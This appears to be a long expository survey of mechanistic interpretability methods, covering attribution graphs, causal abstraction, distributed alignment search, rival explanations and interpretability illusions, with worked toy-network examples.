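All the methods did much better than chance. On the names task, EAP did far better with activations from a second prompt than with averages. We would expect this from Miller and colleagues' results, because the benchmark itself uses a second prompt. On the science questions, the more elaborate methods did worse than the basic one.

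The last column gives a reason not to rely on faithfulness alone. In GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG over inputs came very close to the full model's behaviour, and EAP with averages was much further from it. But EAP with averages was better at finding the known circuit in a different network. Because the two columns come from different networks, they don't prove that faithfulness is misleading, but they do show that the ranking of methods can reverse when the correct circuit is known.

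Three teams entered the circuit part of the competition. One improved results by combining the scores of several methods, and another by resampling the prompts and dropping connections whose effects kept switching between positive and negative. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the best performance ratio rose from 2.30 to 2.43. A ratio above 2 means the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, so this is progress in finding helpful components rather than in describing the whole mechanism.

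### From Dallas to Austin

Attention heads and MLP layers are large components that do different jobs on different prompts, and single neurons are hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses features to build its maps, which are called attribution graphs. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already built a map from features for numbered lists.

They first trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained the replacement to reproduce the original outputs with few active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

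For a smaller research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So to study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each word, and the factors used in normalisation. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

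Freezing these parts also makes the direct effects between features add up:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 6 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it adds 3 to that feature's input. If other features add 0.5 and the error terms add −0.4, the "Texas" feature receives 3.1 in total, and it becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold.

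A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the less influential parts, and researchers then group similar features by hand. To measure influence, the algorithm adds up the strengths of all paths but ignores whether each connection is positive or negative, so two strong paths that cancel each other would both look important.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a sentence that stops just before naming the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

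Lindsey and colleagues then tested these steps in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues changed the middle of the chain. They suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so this is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital.

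The test doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activations, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. Some swaps to places other than US states also needed larger adjustments before the answer changed.

In another case, such predictions were partly right. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the same tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

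### Where the trace breaks

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computes.

One reason an attribution graph can fail is that it holds the attention patterns fixed. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that made the model attend there. Similarly, in the circuit for names, a graph could trace the output back to "Mary" but would not show how the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John". The experiments that test the graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal this omission.

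The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which can make an explanation incomplete. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question, researchers may need to know why the features for being unable to answer were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such cases by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

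Long chains are also less reliable than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph was generally a good guide to the effect of ablating the first (rank correlation of 0.72). But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later and then diverged considerably over further layers.

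The number of steps in a chain also depends on the tool. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a replacement model with separate features for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. A replacement model whose features write to many layers reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer in the original model, it hides that process.

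Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, so other researchers can look for similar failures. Ameisen and colleagues found one such failure when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, and the graph contained active features related to refusal. But almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had activated those features.

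## When does a simple algorithm correctly describe a network?

If the model first finds the state and then names its capital, swapping the state in the middle of the run should change the capital. In the Dallas experiment, it did. Causal abstraction uses this kind of check to define when a description is correct. A simple algorithm correctly describes a network if interventions on the algorithm and on the network always have matching effects, under a fixed translation between the two.

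An algorithm can give the same answers as a network without describing how the network computes them, because different procedures can produce the same answers. One calculator might work out 3 × 4 by adding three 4s, and another might look it up in a table. Changing the running total halfway through would affect the first calculator's answer, but the second has no running total.

### Translate first or intervene first

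The translation has two parts. One, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues require that, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

For the left side, we change the network, let it finish its run and translate the result. For the right side, we translate the change, make it in the algorithm and let the algorithm finish. In the strictest version, each of the algorithm's variables also has its own group of network variables. These groups can't overlap, but some network variables may belong to none of them.

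Some interventions on a network have no counterpart in the algorithm. For example, if a neuron only ever takes the values 0 and 1, setting it to 50 may have none. Researchers therefore mostly use interchange interventions, this theory's name for activation patching, which copy values from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base).

### Swapping one comparison

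A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers three algorithms for this task. The first compares each pair and then compares the two results. The second compares the left pair, then does the rest in one step. The third copies x₁, then computes the answer in one step. All three give the right answer on every input, but they predict different results when we swap in an intermediate value from another input. Suppose the base input is A, A, B, C, for which the answer is false, and the source input is D, D, E, E.

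| Algorithm | Value copied from the source | Calculation after the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | Left pair: same | same = different | False |
| Both comparisons | Right pair: same | same = same | True |
| Left comparison only | Left pair: same | same = different | False |
| Copy of x₁ | x₁: D | (D = A) = (B = C) | True |

To test the first algorithm, we need a network and a guess about where it stores the two comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of a network with hand-picked weights. In a simplified version, each object is 0 or 1, and two neurons measure the difference within the left pair:

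h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Their sum, L, is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Two more neurons do the same for the right pair, with sum R. The network answers true if the following score is zero or less:

score = |L − R| − 0.99 × (L + R)

On the base input 0, 0, 0, 1, L is 0 and R is 1. The score is 0.01, so the network answers false. In the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, the left pair differs. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source, L becomes 1, the score falls to −1.98 and the network answers true. The algorithm also predicts true, because the left and right pairs now both count as different.

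Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100 per cent. If we had assumed that h₁ alone stores the left comparison, we would have missed every source in which x₂ is larger than x₁. Swapping only h₁ gives an IIA of 69 per cent over all pairs of inputs. Chance is 50 per cent, so an IIA above chance can result from finding only half of a variable.

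### Learning a rotation

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p AND q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Copying p from the source into the base should make the output true. If we treat h₁ as the network's representation of p and copy its value from the source, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs false. This seems to show that the network doesn't represent p and q as separate variables.

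But h₁ and h₂ are p and q on axes rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the axes back, the coordinates are exactly p and q. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source, keep the second from the base, and return to the original axes. This gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation in layers with hundreds or thousands of activations. Writing R for the rotation and h for the layer's activations, each trial takes four steps:

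1. Run the network on the base and the source, and calculate R × h for each.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Undo the rotation and let the rest of the network recompute.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R slightly to bring the two closer.

The network's own weights never change. The researcher has to choose k, although a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it as well. DAS is still used on language models. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how models choose pronouns.

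On hierarchical equality, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a rotation with an IIA of 100 per cent for the algorithm that makes both comparisons. They also reached 100 per cent on a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The algorithm for this task had one intermediate variable, which represented whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

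The two perfect scores have different explanations. In the language model, the part that DAS found could be split into a separate representation of each word. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swaps worked even though the model had not yet computed the relation at that point. In the equality network, the researchers could not split the comparisons into representations of the objects. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a set of coordinates carries enough information to determine a variable's value, but the network may not yet have computed that value.

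### A map for every algorithm

A rotation can only mix activations in fixed proportions, so it is a linear map. The general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. It permits any alignment map that translates a layer's activations one-to-one into new coordinates and back. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, there is a map under which *any* algorithm for a task correctly describes *any* network, as long as five assumptions hold:

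- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
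- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, including those that copy a value from a run that already contains a swap.

The proof builds a lookup table into the map. Suppose the map gives a layer two new coordinates and sets both to the number of the input. An ordinary run on input 7 gives (7, 7), and one on input 3 gives (3, 3). If the first coordinate stands for the left comparison, copying it from input 3 into the run on input 7 gives (3, 7). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. We work out what the algorithm would answer with the left comparison from input 3 and everything else from input 7, then choose activations that lead the network to that answer. Doing this for every combination gives a perfect IIA.

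The network contributes very little to this result. It has to preserve the input and respond to the activations it receives, but the map carries out the algorithm. The map's entries follow no pattern that would help predict the next one, which is why Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, if we ignore numerical rounding. They concede that the first assumption fails for some networks. It fails for the small equality network in their own experiments, whose inputs are lists of real numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there.

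### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on large sets of swaps and tested them on new swaps. They compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were small neural networks that could be run backwards. Some of the networks they studied were untrained, so their weights were still random.

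| Network | Algorithm | Non-linear map's IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Small equality network, trained | Both comparisons, or left only | Near 100% in every layer |
| Small equality network, trained | Copy of x₁ | About 50% |
| Small equality network, untrained | Both comparisons | Over 80% (best of five attempts) |
| Pythia language models, untrained | Order of names | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, untrained, tested on new names | Order of names | Low |

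The layer where a variable appears to be can depend on the map used to find it. In the trained equality network, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this drop disappeared with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network makes the comparisons early and then discards or transforms them.

The algorithm that copies x₁ scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Further tests suggested that the network still contained the information about x₁, so Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not powerful enough to use it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a map can exist even if a particular method can't learn it.

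The language experiments used the names task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, as in Mary, John, John, Mary. The answer is the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with untrained models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with 100 per cent accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

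These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also reveal a gap in the test. When the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong in an untrained model. For such a model, no map can score 100 per cent if the tests include enough of these empty swaps. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, points out that IIA on empty swaps is the network's ordinary accuracy. Reporting that accuracy next to the IIA would expose a network that can't do the task, but not one that does it by a different method.

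While the largest Pythia model was being trained, a rotation's IIA followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100 per cent from the start. Yet even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, the test can no longer reject any algorithm.

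### A rock that runs a program

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost anything implements almost any program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, C in four seconds, while a rock in the sun warms through four slightly different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures "A", the second "B" and the fourth "C", the rock goes through the same states as the program.

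The usual reply is that a real computer must also respond correctly to inputs it didn't receive. If a different input would have sent the program to state D, the rock should have a state that represents that input and would have led to a temperature that represents D. The philosopher David Chalmers added that the program's variables must correspond to separate parts of the object, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes these demands precise by comparing the effects of interventions on separate variables.

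Geiger, Harding and Icard see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it succeeds against a definition that already includes causes and counterfactuals. It is weaker in another respect, because it doesn't apply to rocks, which don't solve the task or preserve all their inputs. The theorem leaves a network's overall behaviour fixed but makes the choice between internal algorithms arbitrary, which is the choice interpretability researchers want to make.

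### An explanation that works on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if *some* translation, however contorted, makes the interventions match. Someone who has that translation can set "the left pair matches" to true or false, leave the other variables alone, and get the answer the algorithm predicts. This gives them control over the network, and an account of causation based only on control can hardly require more.

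They show how odd this can look with a circuit that compares the left pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never compares the right pair. But the right pair matches exactly when the left comparison and the final answer agree, so we can define a "right comparison" from those two values. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that makes both comparisons. However, to change the left comparison without changing the right one, an experimenter must also overwrite the final answer, and so has to work out the answer from the two comparisons, which the circuit was supposed to do.

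Many people would deny that this circuit uses the two-comparison algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the objection is really about explanation. We usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as explain the behaviour we have already recorded. If we say that a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect her to solve it with arrows too. The algorithm explains her success only if she would apply the same comparisons to arrows.

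The test with new names supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with a powerful map.

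Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate the point when they say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. Their claim fits the results for the algorithm that copies x₁, but non-linear maps did well on the other algorithms, including on new sentences that reused familiar names.

The main weakness of this reply is that whether an alignment generalises depends on which inputs count as new. The untrained model, for example, passed with new sentences but failed with new names. A trained model that passes with new names might still fail with a new sentence structure or another language. The reply therefore replaces the question of which maps we may use with the question of how far the explanation must extend, which depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who only needs to predict answers to English questions can reasonably require less generalisation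 than one who wants to know what a model will do in any language.

A map could also generalise without help from the network. An untrained transformer preserves its input, so a powerful enough map could in principle learn to read the order of any two names and succeed on new inputs by doing the task itself. To check for this, we can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and test it on the same new inputs. In the names experiment, the untrained copy failed this test, so the trained model's success is good evidence that training had changed something relevant. It is weaker evidence for this particular algorithm, since another algorithm might also have passed.

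The reply therefore answers the charge that causal abstraction is empty, because it gives researchers a test that some alignments fail. Researchers still have to choose which maps to allow before they run the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task, and Sutter and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear codes in small recurrent networks. So far, the restriction seems to rule out few correct descriptions of language models. But most researchers have searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss exceptions.

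*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter rule that also limits the size of the linear maps. The maps can't stretch any pattern of activations, so they can't turn a trace of information that the network hardly uses into a strong signal. Like any linear restriction, such a rule would exclude the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but it would also exclude variables that the network encodes along a curve.

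Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, allow non-linear changes of coordinates but limit which coordinates can be mixed. They start with coordinates already sorted into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They prove that changing the coordinates within a block in any reversible way, and then rearranging the coordinates, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. Any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

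Their example of a harmful change of coordinates has two variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. The new first coordinate, Y₁, is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 if they match, and Y₂ is just X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁, so the value given to Y₁ depends on the system's current state. Recovering X₁ also requires both new coordinates. Once researchers have the right blocks, they can use the theorem to identify which changes are harmless. They still need another way to find the blocks, and in Sutter and colleagues' construction, the map determines what goes into each one.

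Another approach is to restrict the activations that a swap produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that interventions often push activations outside their normal range, and trains alignments to limit this. That should make many contrived maps harder to learn, but the theorem would still hold. Close to any activations that lead clearly to "true", there are infinitely many others that also lead to "true". The lookup table could use these, and every swap would then stay as close as we like to activations the network produces in an ordinary run.

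*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines three safeguards against contrived maps: separate groups of low-level variables for each high-level variable, a penalty for maps that rule out a real causal influence by assumption, and tests that change several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Researchers can also check which inputs an alignment works for. An IIA of 90 per cent could mean that a tenth of all swaps fail at random, or that the algorithm describes the network correctly on statements but not on questions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) swaps values between every pair of inputs in a sample, then groups the inputs whose values can be swapped successfully. If the groups differ in a recognisable way, the researcher can limit the algorithm to one group or revise it for the others.

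None of these methods proves that a restriction picks out the algorithm a network uses. Researchers can check this only in networks whose mechanism they already know. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where researchers know whether an intervention produced the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism, and uses them to score methods for detecting such errors. Researchers could judge a restriction on alignment maps in the same way, by counting how many wrong algorithms it rejects and how many right ones it keeps.

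## Can rival causal explanations pass the same tests?

In small networks, researchers have found dozens of explanations that pass the same tests, which is why it matters how many wrong algorithms a test lets through. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it. Suppose every customer at a café buys a coffee and a bun, and the receipts show only the total of £5. You can't work out the price of the coffee from any number of these receipts, but you could from a single receipt for a coffee alone. Likewise, a causal explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. If several pass, repeating the same tests won't narrow them down.

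A small network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) shows how this can happen. XOR is true when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. The network has two pairs of neurons:

Sum circuit: s₁ = max(0, A + B) and s₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

Difference circuit: d₁ = max(0, A − B) and d₂ = max(0, B − A)

score = ½(s₁ − 2s₂) + ½(d₁ + d₂)

It answers "true" if the score is above ¼.

| A | B | From the sum circuit | From the difference circuit | Score | Answer |
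|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

If we delete the difference circuit, the score for a true case falls to ½, which is still above ¼, so the sum circuit alone gives all four right answers. The difference circuit alone does too. The two circuits share no neurons and follow different procedures, since the sum circuit counts the 1s and the difference circuit detects a mismatch. We can't distinguish them by testing more inputs, because there are only four. The completeness test would show that neither circuit is the whole mechanism, because deleting either one from the full network leaves every answer unchanged.

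### Listing every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for rival explanations. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. They did this for both of the usual approaches: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then searching for its variables in the network.

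In their XOR example, 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed, with a total of 159 perfect-scoring ways to match the algorithms' variables to parts of the network.

The 85 circuits probably represent far fewer than 85 different ideas, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The result for the algorithms is more troubling because they describe different procedures. The experiment tested only two algorithms, so we don't know how many others would have passed.

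Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that suitable maps exist for rival algorithms, whereas this experiment found rivals by exhaustive search. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so we don't know how many rivals a typical explanation of such a model has. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when such equivalent circuits arise.

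### A microprocessor and a dead salmon

Another way to check a method is to apply it to a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, running three video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were essential for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

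In lesion tests on a microprocessor running three games, disabling certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong from starting. The results were correct, but they fitted two explanations. Each of these transistors could be dedicated to Donkey Kong, or it could perform a general operation that, among the three games, only Donkey Kong needs in order to start. The second explanation is the right one, because the processor's transistors carry out general operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games exist only in the software. Testing a fourth game that needs the same operation would distinguish the two explanations.

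In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has similar problems. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted this better than chance.

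The comparison with the salmon slightly understates what the probe found. A dead fish has no information about the photographs, but an untrained network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a word like "dreadful" usually indicates a bad review. The probe did find real information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training had put it there.

To guard against this mistake, Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to many copies of the network with random weights:

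p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. In BERT, every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test. The test used 20 random copies, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or 0.048. A layer therefore had to beat every copy to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test could easily miss a modest effect of training.

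### Explanations as estimates

Beating a random network is, as Méloux and colleagues concede, a very low bar. It rules out one alternative but can't choose between two circuits in the same trained network. They therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires researchers to make three choices in advance: the causal questions it must answer, the forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. An explanation's overall error is then

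error of explanation e = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval as well as its best estimate. The proposal would also help with a gap that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out, which is that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

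In the XOR network, both circuits have zero error if we ask only about the four ordinary answers. But we can also ask what happens to the answers if we delete the sum circuit. The explanation "only the sum circuit matters" predicts that the network will then never answer "true", but it sometimes still does. Asking what happens if we delete the difference circuit rules out "only the difference circuit matters" in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both circuits.

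The proposal makes assumptions visible, but Méloux and colleagues tried out only the comparison with random networks, and only on probes and correlations. Nobody has yet shown that the full proposal can narrow down causal explanations of a large model.

### Waking a dormant route

Intervening on a network doesn't always reveal how it works, because the intervention can itself create a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

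h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The neuron h₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The neuron h₂ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy in values from a run on x = 5. We can copy along a direction instead of copying a whole neuron. For example, we can use the diagonal halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes. This changes the activations' component along the diagonal without changing the component at right angles to it. On a graph of h₁ and h₂, we start at (1, 0) and move parallel to the diagonal until we are as far in that direction as (5, 0). That brings us to (3, 2), so h₂ is now 2.

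| Copied from the run on x = 5 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Everything | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Copying both h₁ and h₂ has no effect, but copying only the diagonal direction between them changes the output as much as copying everything. The variation along the diagonal comes from h₁, and its effect on the output comes from h₂. A researcher who saw only the third row might conclude that the network stores x along the diagonal.

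Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look in the layer 8 MLP for a direction encoding the position of the names. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that it contributed little. Copying the whole MLP layer from a sentence with the names in the opposite order strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8 per cent. Copying only the direction found by DAS weakened it by 47 per cent.

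The weights that lead out of this MLP turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which the activations can vary don't affect the MLP's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 47 to 14 per cent. If the direction had carried the signal, removing that part should have made little difference. In a similar test, the effect of a direction found the same way in the residual stream fell only from 141 to 128 per cent.

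They expect such misleading directions in every MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also show that copying a single direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, like those ROME makes. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where patching has little effect, since an edit could use a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

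### Is the dormant route an illusion?

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected to the word "illusion". They argued that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in real models resulted from how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) quote Wu and colleagues as interpreting well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

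The copying network shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can also describe its three neurons using the diagonal, the perpendicular direction in the same plane, and h₃. In an ordinary run, the diagonal contributes x to the output, the perpendicular direction contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. On this description, the diagonal is a working route whose effect the perpendicular direction cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. They reply that a similar redescription of a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and they find it implausible that so many layers contain routes that cancel so exactly.

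Both sides can accept the same measurements. The GPT-2 result counts against the MLP direction as an explanation of how the network produced its answer, because the whole layer contributed almost nothing. Intervening on that direction can still change the answer. The two sides disagree about whether this is enough to call the direction the place where the network stores the variable.

### A part that does more than the whole

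Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, had a larger effect (141 per cent) than copying the entire residual stream at the same point (124 per cent). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that, for small changes, the effects of copying each of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the copying network, the diagonal adds 4 to the output, the direction at right angles to it subtracts 4, and h₃ adds 4, for a total change of 4.

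When all the tests share the same two possible answers, the largest effect of any single direction is approximately

largest effect = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ) × effect of the whole state

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. In the copying network, θ is about 72 degrees, so some direction has 2.1 times the effect of the whole. Copying it would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although even a real input of 5 gives only 5. A method that rewards larger effects will choose this direction over h₃.

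In the two-answer tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, the median angle was about 80 degrees, for which the formula gives a factor of more than 3. On film reviews in a small Qwen model, the direction that DAS learned changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole final state did. When they changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. This is strong evidence that the excess came mainly from the objective.

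They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. This check detects exaggerated effects but misses some dormant routes. In the copying network, copying the diagonal has exactly the same effect as copying the whole layer, so the diagonal would pass. Comparing its effect with that of copying just h₁ and h₂ would expose the dormant route.

### Activations that never occur

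Another warning sign is that no input produces the patched state (3, 2, 1), because in ordinary runs of the copying network h₂ is always 0 and h₁ always equals h₃. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless departures from the normal range, which later layers ignore, and harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways. In these terms, the change in h₁ is harmless and the change in h₂ is harmful.

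Harmful changes can also work through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that intervening on learned directions sometimes affected the output at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These effects were usually small and came largely from changes in how much later heads attended to those places. Freezing the attention patterns is therefore a useful extra test.

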